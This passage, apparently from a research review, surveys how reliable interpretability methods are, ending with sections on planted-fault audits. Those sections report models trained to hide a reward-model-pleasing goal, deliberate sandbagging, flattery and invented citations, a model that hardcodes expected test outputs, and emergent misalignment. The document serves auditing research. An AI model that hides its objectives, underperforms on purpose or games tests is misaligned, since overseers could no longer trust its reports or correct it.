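Practical search methods may be finding quasi-minimal circuits even though nobody designed them to. Adolfi and colleagues discuss an algorithm, proposed by Arthur Conmy and colleagues in 2023, that goes through a network's components and removes each one that barely affects the behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the NP-hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why published circuits often contain unnecessary components, fail on inputs outside the test set, and vary with the settings of the search. The explanation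 is plausible, but Adolfi and colleagues didn't test it experimentally.

Two other searches are feasible. Researchers can quickly find all neurons that are active above some threshold on one set of inputs, such as questions about treaties, and below it on another, such as questions about cooking, because they can check each neuron separately. They can also test a short list of candidate neurons for redundancy by removing every combination of them. With 20 candidates, there are about a million combinations.

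### What the hardness results leave open

NP-hardness describes how the time needed for a search grows in the worst case, so it doesn't determine how long the search would take for any particular network. Someone designed the party network as a puzzle, and gradual training on text may produce networks that are much easier to search. Computer scientists already solve many large instances of NP-complete problems with specialised programs. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate the NP-complete circuit problems into a form that these programs accept.

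They doubt that trained networks are generally easy to search, and cite the mixed results of existing search methods. That evidence is weak, since a poor method can fail even on an easy problem. Redundancy might make a working circuit easier to find because the network would contain more of them, but it would also leave more rival explanations.

The worst case matters more if someone may have designed the network to mislead. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some deliberately planted flaws provably cannot be detected efficiently.

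The theorems also concern multilayer perceptrons, with each neuron as a separate component. Transformers contain such perceptrons, so the results are relevant to searches for individual neurons in language models, but less relevant to searches over whole attention heads. The circuits must also reproduce the network's output exactly, and the approximation results allow a larger circuit but not a less accurate one. Published circuits typically account for only part of a behaviour, and Adolfi and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether accepting some error in the output would make the search easier.

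Finally, the results rule out efficient algorithms only if P differs from NP, a question still open in early December 2026. If P equalled NP, the problems at the next level would also be solvable in polynomial time, although the algorithms could still be far too slow in practice.

### Circuits that come with a proof

Hadad and colleagues accept the heavy computation and search for circuits guaranteed to behave much like the full network. They use a program called a verifier to prove that, given the same input, the network and a candidate circuit never produce outputs that differ by more than a set tolerance. The proof covers a continuous range of inputs around a few chosen images, for instance every version of a digit in which each pixel changes by at most 0.01. A finite set of tests could not cover that range, though it is still a small part of all possible inputs.

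They tried this on four image-processing networks and compared it with a search that tested only the chosen images. Both methods started with the full network and removed components one at a time.

| Network's task | Components | Average time, testing only | Circuits from testing that held across the range | Average time, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding a taxiing aircraft | 8 | 0.01 seconds | 9.5% | 180 seconds |
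| Recognising digits | 31 | 0.31 seconds | 19.2% | 612 seconds |
| Recognising traffic signs | 48 | 0.11 seconds | 27.6% | 991 seconds |
| Recognising objects | 72 | 0.23 seconds | 46.5% | 2,971 seconds |

The percentages cannot be compared between rows because the ranges and tolerances differ. Within each row, most circuits found by testing alone failed somewhere very close to the images used to find them. The circuits with proofs were larger by only one to three components on average.

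Guarantees over wider ranges can make circuits much less informative about the cause of a failure, because the circuits can grow to include nearly the whole network. When Hadad and colleagues allowed each pixel in the digit images to change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average circuit grew from about 16 of the 31 components to about 29.

They also show that a simple search can achieve more than quasi-minimality if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. One pass through the network then gives a subset-minimal circuit. The condition fails in the XOR example, where {v₁} works and {v₁, v₂} does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that it holds if the guarantee covers a wide enough range of replacement values for the excluded components, and if any mixture of values from different inputs counts as possible. The last requirement is hard to meet because components depend on each other,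 so a mixture may not match any real input.

This is consistent with the hardness results. Adolfi and colleagues had left open how hard it is to find a subset-minimal circuit of any size. Also, the simple search needs only one check per component, but each check is a verification problem, which is NP-hard for common kinds of network.

Under the same condition, researchers can compute a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit without finding the circuit. They look for small sets of components whose removal breaks the full network. Suppose removing component a breaks the network, and removing components b and c together also breaks it. Every working circuit must then contain a and at least one of b and c, so it has at least two components. In experiments on the digit network, some circuits from the simple search matched the lower bound, so they were as small as possible.

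All four networks process images, and the largest has 72 components, fewer than half the number of attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to scale as verifiers improve, but acknowledge that current verifiers are still limited on state-of-the-art models. For now, these results show that worst-case hardness doesn't prevent exact work on small networks, but not that the same work is possible on a language model.

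### Explanations shorter than the model

Even unlimited computing power could not make some explanations both short and exact. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the model. The complexity of a function, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, which is known as its Kolmogorov complexity. If f is the model and g the explanation, then

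if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for some input x

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model. The proof is short. If g matched f on every input, the program for g would also be a program for f, so f could not need a longer one.

Suppose a model has memorised the dates of 1,000 treaties, spread over 1,000 years with no pattern. Each date takes about 10 bits to record, so an exact description needs roughly 10,000 bits. A much shorter rule, such as "give a typical year for the region", must get some of the dates wrong.

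The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of K, but it makes clear that an explanation's length has to be compared with the length of the shortest exact description, not the number of weights. For example, a network with a million weights that computes XOR has a very short exact explanation. No general method can calculate the shortest length for a real model, because ruling out a shorter program may require knowing whether that program would ever finish running.

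The theorem guarantees an error on at least one input, but that input might never arise in practice. Rao also argues that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. The theorem alone does not support this, since an error on one rare input could well be negligible.

It also places little restriction on the explanation of a single failure. An explanation of why the model gave 1724 on one prompt doesn't have to reproduce the model's answers to every other prompt, and Rao notes that local explanations can be much simpler than global ones.

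### Why undecidability does not settle the matter

A more sweeping argument is that explaining AI models is impossible because many questions about computer programs are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly in every case. The best-known example is whether a program will ever stop. Rice's theorem (1953) extends undecidability to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or all lack.

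These results concern methods that must work for every possible program, including programs that run forever and use unlimited memory. A fixed network is much more restricted. It performs a fixed number of operations for each token, so it always finishes, and it accepts only finitely many prompts if their length has a limit. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and reads at most 1,024 at a time, which allows about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ prompts. In principle, a computer could run the network on all of them and settle any question about its outputs. Such questions are therefore decidable, although running every prompt would take far too much computation in practice.

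Undecidability can return if a model runs as an agent in an endless loop and stores notes in a memory that can grow without limit. There may then be no general method for determining whether it will ever take a certain action. But a failure that has already happened took a finite number of steps, and researchers who recorded the inputs and any random choices can rerun those steps.

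## How reliable the measurements are

If two researchers investigate why a model dates the Treaty of Halvern to 1724, and one blames the early layers while the other blames the late ones, they may disagree because of the settings they chose rather than anything in the model. Agreement wouldn't show that their explanation is correct, because some tools return a plausible explanation even for a network that has learned nothing.

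### Tests on random networks

In a 2009 experiment, neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations and tested many small regions of its brain for a response, without correcting for the number of tests. The salmon seemed to show signs of social emotion. At the usual threshold, one test in twenty gives a positive result by chance, so 1,000 tests on a dead fish should produce about 50 false positives.

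*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar experiment on BERT, an early language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. The researchers gave it 300 film-review sentences and looked for patterns in its activations that correlated with whether the review was favourable. They found weak correlations, which would probably disappear after correcting for the number of tests. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations, and it predicted the sentiment better than chance.

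A probe's accuracy can be far above chance, and remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, without the network using the information the probe finds. Even a network with random weights has different activations for "terrible" and "wonderful", so a probe can learn which words tend to appear in favourable reviews. That information comes from the text, and the network need not have computed anything with it.

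A better comparison is with a null model, a network known to lack the mechanism in question. Researchers randomise the weights many times, apply the same method to each random network, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 100 random networks scores as high, p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

Comparing probes on trained networks with probes on random ones makes some results look much weaker. Probes on the trained BERT predicted sentiment well above chance in every layer, but in no layer did their results differ significantly from those on 100 random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, the results differed significantly only in the middle layers. By contrast, probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's final layers did clearly better than probes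 on 100 comparison networks. Those networks had random layers but kept the trained embeddings, the initial list of numbers for each token. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, so if the probes had been compared only with guessing, later layers would have seemed to add information that was already in the embeddings.

A null model built from random networks mainly stops researchers from mistaking information in the input for something the network learned to compute. It would also have exposed the problem with flexible maps that matched even untrained Pythia models to an algorithm. But results may still vary between samples of data, which only repeated runs can reveal, and even the best permitted explanation may fit poorly. Several incompatible explanations may also fit the trained network better than any random one, and the test then gives no reason to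 choose between them. Random networks also test only for false alarms, so to check for missed causes, researchers need a network in which they have planted a known one.

For the treaty error, a fully random network would be too weak a baseline because it can't answer questions about treaties at all. A copy of the model with one layer randomised, or a version saved partway through training, would be a more informative baseline.

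Sparse autoencoders can also produce convincing results on random networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised copies of those models. A language model described each sampled feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other texts activated the feature. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones, and the gap was narrower for larger models. In a control where each token got new random numbers every time it appeared, scores were near chance.

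The features did differ in a way the scores didn't measure. In random networks they tended to be active on only one or a few tokens, so a description such as "the word 'treaty'" was accurate and easy to check. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found learned computation, but they accept that some features clearly reflect it.

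*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the model. One version kept the features' directions at their random starting values, another did the same for the weights that determine when a feature is active, and a third let the directions move only a limited distance. On activations from language models, these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for the quality of feature descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 versus 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 versus 0.72 for making targeted edits.

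The third version still leaves considerable room for learning, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of 0.6. Even so, standard scores change very little when researchers freeze or restrict half of the autoencoder, so they are weak evidence that its features are the model's own.

### Thousands of ways to find one circuit

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much an explanation depends on the analyst's choices. European Union law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same software would file compatible accounts. The test case was the names task in GPT-2 small. Mahale fixed the plan in advance and varied seven kinds of choice, taking every option from a published implementation:

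- the quantity by which the search scores connections (seven options)
- the method of ablation (seven)
- the prompts that supply replacement activations (four, for the five ablation methods that need them)
- the metric for evaluating a circuit (four)
- the threshold that determines the circuit's size (three)
- the form of the prompts (two)
- the random seed, which selects the prompts (five)

These choices allow 18,480 combinations. One of the seven scoring options crashed every time, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of those, and the remaining 7,561 produced a circuit.

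A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers dominated (early, middle or late) and whether few, a moderate number or many components took part. There were nine possible claims. Mahale then calculated how often two settings led to different claims:

share of pairs that differ = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

where n is the number of settings that gave a particular claim, the sum runs over the nine claims, and N is 7,561. If all nine had been equally common, the result would have been about 89%. It was 73.2%. The commonest claim, from 41.1% of settings, was that many components took part and early layers dominated. The next, from 28.5%, was that few components took part and late layers dominated.

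The circuits had few connections in common. For a typical pair, only 4% of the connections in either circuit were in both, compared with about 0.3% for random circuits of typical size. The circuits also succeeded on different prompts, which suggests that they were not just different forms of one mechanism. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given their accuracy.

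Holding the metric constant reduced disagreement more than holding any of the other six choices constant, but claims still differed in 59.4% of pairs. Holding the ablation method constant reduced the figure only to 70.1%, and holding the seed constant reduced it to 73.1%. Some disagreement between metrics is expected, because some test whether a circuit is sufficient and others measure the damage from removing it. The threshold also discarded circuits very unevenly, so 52% of the remaining settings used the same metric, which measures damage.

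Circuit size mattered more than any of the seven choices. Among circuits with the same number of connections, claims differed in only 27.5% of pairs. The disagreement over early and late layers is therefore partly a difference between large and small circuits. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 connections, nearly a third of the network's 32,491, led to the same claim, which must have been the most common one. About three quarters of the circuits with few components pointed to late layers. Size does not explain all of the disagreement, because the dominant layers still differed in 27.1% of pairs when Mahale removed size from the claims and compared only circuits of equal size.

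At fixed size, the circuits the search found were also more consistent than random ones, which led to different claims in 42.3% of pairs, so the search does extract some information. This advantage comes from circuits of up to 200 connections. Between 500 and 2,000 connections, random circuits were more consistent, but only because a large random selection includes nearly every component and so almost always leads to the same claim.

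Mahale proposes accepting a claim only if a large enough share of defensible settings supports it. Even when the required share was a lenient 80%, no version of the claims passed. The closest was a very coarse version with two possible claims, where 72.9% of settings supported the more common one.

These results all come from one small model and one task. Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160m but has not yet run it, and larger models could be either more or less consistent. Researchers who trace the treaty error to a circuit can run the same kind of check by repeating the search with other reasonable settings and reporting how many of the results agree.

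### Rewording the prompt

If a feature for treaty dates is active when someone asks when the Treaty of Halvern was signed, it should also be active when they ask what year the two states concluded it. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tested how reliably features from sparse autoencoders and transcoders stay active when a question is reworded like this. Transcoders are similar to sparse autoencoders, but they learn to predict an MLP's output from its input.

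The tests used three levels of paraphrase. A minor paraphrase replaced one word with a synonym from a standard dictionary, a medium one replaced every content word before a chosen target word, and a major one was a language model's rewrite of the sentence. Ladner and Althoff recorded the range of each activation across the paraphrases. They then searched those ranges for the combination of activations that changed the 20 strongest features the most.

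They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. If the two lists share 10 of their 20 features, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. These are the averages across layers:

| Model and tool | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
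| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B, autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.13 means about 5 of the 20 features remain, and 0.79 means about 18. In the worst layer of GPT-2, major paraphrases reduced the autoencoder's overlap to 0.05, or about 2 features.

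Ordinary rewording would probably change the active features less, because the search looked for the worst case and the combination it found may not correspond to any real sentence. The researchers also chose target words with many meanings. In their main example, four of the top eight features activated by a request about how to "culture" a sample were biological, and the search found activations at which all four dropped out. The paper lists replacing "someone" with "somebody" as a permitted substitution, but that swap alone may not have the same effect.

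Some of the change may also come from the model itself. GPT-2's next-token prediction changed for 21% of the minor paraphrases. If rewording changes what the model computes, an accurate tool should show different features.

To assess the tools separately from the model, Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to prove an upper limit on how far each tool's output could be from the activations it was supposed to reproduce, across the whole range of paraphrase activations. The errors were substantial and tended to grow in later layers. They then retrained an autoencoder for GPT-2's sixth layer with a penalty on the errors possible across a range of activations, not just on those for individual examples. This verification-aware training lowered the proved limit by about 90%. It also reduced the average number of active features on an unaltered sentence from 74 to 14, though accuracy fell slightly.

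The guarantee is still loose. The median limit after retraining was about 50, while the paraphrases typically moved an activation less than 1 from the middle of its range. Only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to stay on the list, though more may stay in practice. Retraining has so far helped the autoencoder reproduce the activations more accurately but has not made its features dependable. The proofs also cover only one layer at a time, not yet a whole language model.

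### Finding the same features twice

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how much a sparse autoencoder's features depend on its random starting weights. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, changing only the random seed. They counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs) and 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

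The results depend heavily on how many features may be active at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari et al., 2026) compared three training runs with different random seeds on Pythia-70m and called a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs. The share of stable features was 64% with 64 active features, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. Most features in the 256 setting were almost never active, but only about 16% of the rest were stable. The paper also cites an earlier study of Llama 3 8B in which two runs shared only 30% of their features.

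Two independent teams might agree less often than these newer figures suggest, because both studies gave every run the same data in the same order. Stability also depends on the type of autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues found that an older design left only 0.3% of features unstable but captured less of the variation in the activations (83%, compared with 89% for their main design).

Unstable features matter less than one might expect from their number. Removing stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Many unstable features responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

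Unstable features aren't simply noise, however, because those from different runs tended to lie in the same region of activation space even when the individual features did not match. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation where several known features lay in one plane. The autoencoders found the plane but divided it into different features each time. If that happens with features related to treaties, a researcher could reasonably report that the region matters to the error, but not that a particular feature in it does.

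Stability also helps to detect false alarms. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly. Training many autoencoders takes a lot of compute, but Lim and colleagues used six measurements from a single run to predict which features were stable. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their predictor ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time. The researchers were surprised to find that features with close neighbours were more likely to recur than isolated ones.

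Finding the same features in every run doesn't show that they are the model's own or that no real features were missed. Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three types recovered 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, although all four captured about 71% of the variation in the activations. The autoencoders found almost exclusively the most common features. If the same is true of language models, a feature for one obscure treaty would be among the least likely to be found.

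An inactive feature also doesn't prove that the information is absent. A general feature for treaty dates might stay inactive on Halvern because a more specific feature carries the same information. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes this as absorption.

### Comparison with simpler tools

An autoencoder could be useful even if its features are incomplete or vary between runs. But when researchers already know what they are looking for, simpler methods often do as well or better.

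Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a test of methods for making a Llama model answer in a chosen language. A simple method shifts the model's activations by the difference between the average activations for different languages. It scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the same approach with autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two versions intervened in different layers, so the autoencoder may not be responsible for the whole gap.

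Results for classifying texts are mixed, partly because studies use baselines of different strength. In some experiments, classifiers using autoencoder features did better than ordinary classifiers that used only the activations at the last token. In another study, the advantage shrank when the ordinary classifier could use activations from the whole text.

Probes also did better than individual autoencoder features on one physics task. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe predicted errors in a model's estimate of direction with a score of 0.925, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No single autoencoder feature passed the validation tests for that task. But the autoencoder did separate two properties of the data that principal component analysis, another unsupervised method, had merged into one.

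The comparison isn't entirely fair to autoencoders, since a probe needs labelled examples and an autoencoder doesn't. If researchers suspect that a model dates treaties by region, they can label treaties by region and train a probe. If they have no idea why the model gives 1724, an autoencoder may suggest explanations they hadn't considered. They would still need to test any explanation by changing the feature and seeing whether the date changes.

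That experiment needs care, because an autoencoder doesn't reproduce activations perfectly. If researchers replace an activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction and switch off one feature, the date might change because of what the reconstruction left out. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a formula that avoids this problem by changing only the feature's contribution:

new activation = original activation + (new feature value − old feature value) × feature direction

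Everything the autoencoder failed to capture then stays unchanged. As with other patches, researchers should also try values the feature has on real prompts, and check that random changes of the same size don't have the same effect.

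## How often a known cause is found

For most model failures, researchers have no known cause to check their explanation against. If they conclude that a model dates the Treaty of Halvern to 1724 because it applies a regional pattern, they can only test this with more experiments. To have a known cause, they can produce the failure themselves. For example, they could take a model that gives the right year, 1742, and fine-tune it, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. If the data were invented articles that say 1724, they could then ask colleagues who don't know about the articles to find out what is wrong with the model. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted fault a model organism.

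Planting a known fault in a model and asking investigators to find it is the strongest test available for a method of explanation, because researchers can tell when an answer is wrong, even if it sounds plausible. However, a planted fault may be simpler or easier to see than one that arises in ordinary training. The researchers also know what they put into the training data, but usually not what computation the network learned from it. Most of these tests can therefore check whether an investigator has named the faulty behaviour or the data behind it, but can't check an account of the internal cause in the same way.

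### Planted bugs in image classifiers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several kinds of bug in image classifiers and tested whether feature attributions revealed them. For one bug, they placed every bird in the training images against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The trained network sorted pictures of empty sky and empty forest with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use the background.

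Adebayo and colleagues compared attributions from 15 methods with an ideal map that gives all importance to the background. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random noise scores almost zero, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a looser standard.

Attributions were less useful for finding wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues swapped the labels of 10% of the training images, then compared the attribution for a mislabelled image with the one from a network that had learned the same image with its correct label. The two looked similar for every method, with similarity scores from 0.73 to 0.99, so the attribution gave little sign of the error. In another test, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the top layer, and several methods still produced attributions that looked nearly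 the same.

They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw images of dogs with the model's predictions and attributions, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. Median ratings with the three attribution methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Participants rejected the model with wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see that it named the wrong breed. Attributions might matter more in tasks where users can't judge the answer themselves.

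### Auditing games

In an auditing game, investigators look for a planted behaviour without knowing what it is. For a game at Anthropic in 2025, researchers trained a language model to please its reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to hide this objective. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four human teams found the objective. Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques in the game, so this result doesn't show how much looking inside the model contributed. Four teams and one model are also too few to estimate a general success rate.

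*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes another game, in which investigators had to distinguish models trained to underperform on tests from harmless ones. They classified only one of five models correctly in the first round, and two once they could train the models themselves. In the first round they wrongly flagged all three harmless models, a mistake that investigators can't make in a game where every model is faulty.

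Games with human teams are slow, and a team cannot replay one after learning the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour with either conversations that demonstrated it or fictional documents that described it, then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. These combinations produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The investigator could chat with a model and, in most configurations, use one additional tool. A run succeeded if any of the investigator's ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour.

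With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them used the target model's internals. They used a second language model to write many varied inputs, such as fragments of text for the target to continue or opening words for its answer. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) classes such methods as black-box because they use only input and output tokens, but some of them require more access than an ordinary chat service provides.

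The five tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference to the rate when the behaviour came from conversations, and they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

Sheshadri and colleagues give one example in which a sparse autoencoder helped. A model expressed scepticism about laws to regulate AI, which the investigator discovered in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With an autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance, the investigator succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, but two of the behavioural tools led to success in 15 of 16. The result may not carry over to new models, because this model was among the 12 used to develop the tools. All 12 had the weaker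 training against confession, which might partly explain why internal tools did better on such models.

The investigator did not always find the behaviour, even when it had relevant evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, and a more capable one might make better use of the same evidence.

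Better internal tools can also change the comparison with behavioural tools. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an improved way to steer models towards honesty by adding a direction to their activations. On two groups of models trained with documents, it raised the discovery rate from about 42–44% to 83–91%, roughly matching the 83–87% reached by the best behavioural tool in the original benchmark. Sheshadri and colleagues had found these models easier to audit.

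Sometimes an audit fails because the behaviour was not successfully planted in the model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and the researchers had to be confident that this rate was at least 20 percentage points higher than an unaltered model's. Seven models passed, so an investigator who finds nothing unusual in one of the other six may be largely right.

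### Traces of narrow training

The way researchers plant a fault can make it easier to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models on 10,000 ordinary web texts before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated

average difference = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

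To interpret this difference, they found the tokens most strongly associated with it, and they also added a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model wrote. The web texts were unrelated to baking, but after the model was fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the tokens included "Culinary". With the multiple added, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about cakes.

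Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models, including one that came to prefer cats after training on lists of numbers. An AI agent that saw the interpreted differences and could send five prompts identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could send 50 prompts but did not see the differences. The first agent also recovered substantial detail for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

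Minder and colleagues suspect that these traces come from narrow training data. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict them slightly better by always favouring words about baking. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned models' activations along the average difference with its value from the original model. The fine-tuned models then predicted their training documents less well, and two of the three predicted ordinary text better.

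Mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces. Even one unrelated document for every ten about the planted subject weakened them substantially, and with equal numbers of both, the agents on average did no better than name the general subject. In one model, though, mixing also meant that the model learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace. A single web page with the wrong date for the Treaty of Halvern would probably be even harder to detect this way, because training on it would do little to make the model favour words about treaties in every context.

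A planted fault might also be easy to detect only because the model shows it often. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to control for this. They trained 61 models of about a billion parameters, each to have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Interpretability tools still found the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. The training method that made it easiest to find varied with the quirk, the tool and the type of model.

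A more consistent pattern was that quirks were often harder to detect when Szablewski and colleagues worked them into the data for a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how natural faults arise. They also trained 96 further models on the outputs of models that already had a quirk, and the tools generally did much worse on these. The tools may therefore also struggle to detect faults in cases of recursive contamination, where models pick up faults from other models' outputs.

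*How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a realistic model with a planted behaviour should keep its general abilities, and that its writing and activations should look natural on ordinary prompts. It also compares earlier work, and reports that the paper on Anthropic's 2025 game measured only how often the model showed the planted behaviour.

Some evidence suggests that success on planted faults doesn't carry over to natural ones. The three tools that failed to improve predictions in the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues had all helped in earlier auditing games, where the behaviours were planted. An overnight attempt by the model Claude Fable 5 to improve the prompts and settings made no difference. But the tasks differed, since an auditor has to discover an unknown behaviour, while these predictors had to judge whether an edit would change a known one.

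### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, researchers train a narrow fault into a model and a much broader one appears. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ways to get money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

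Wang and colleagues looked for the internal cause by comparing GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They ran both versions on 44 prompts likely to elicit bad behaviour, and used a sparse autoencoder to represent the activations with 2.1 million features. They selected 1,000 features whose activity had risen after fine-tuning, then added each one's direction to the original model's activations. They found ten that strongly affected misalignment. The strongest, which they call the toxic persona feature, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others were related to sarcasm.

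Wang and colleagues suggest that a network learns to represent many kinds of characters during pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens the features for characters who would give it, because this makes the training answers more likely. Since those characters also do other bad things, the model misbehaves on unrelated subjects. This plausibly explains how a model trained on bad advice about cars could end up suggesting a bank robbery.

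Interventions support the explanation. Adding the toxic persona feature's direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. The change in the feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison. But the feature also became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, a level at which the tests detected no misaligned answers. Increased activity may therefore be a useful early warning, but it doesn't by itself establish that a model will misbehave.

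In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four openly available models. As a control, they steered three of the models with randomly chosen features whose activity had also risen during fine-tuning. They measured the highest rate of misaligned answers each feature could produce without making the model incoherent. This rate averaged at most 0.2% for the random features, compared with 2.2–4.6% for features chosen by their meaning. Only about a fifth of the features chosen by meaning had a clear effect, and a larger rise in activity didn't predict a stronger effect.

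Steering is also limited as evidence about the original cause. In Gemma 3 27B, steering one feature made 62% of responses misaligned, while fine-tuning had made at most 35% misaligned. This shows that the feature can cause misalignment, but not how much it contributed after fine-tuning. The features that induced the most misalignment in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 did not reliably suppress it, but strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty in Gemma 2 reduced misaligned answers from 27.5% to 1.25%.

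Fine-tuning had weakened that politeness feature, so its weakening may have contributed to the problem. But strengthening it could also have overridden some other cause. A more informative experiment would return each suspected feature to its value before fine-tuning and let the rest of the network respond.

The persona explanation is also incomplete because different training sets led to different mixtures of bad behaviour, and no single feature reproduced any of those mixtures. The toxic persona feature, for example, increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors. Wang and colleagues say that understanding how the features interact to produce behaviour may require circuit analysis.

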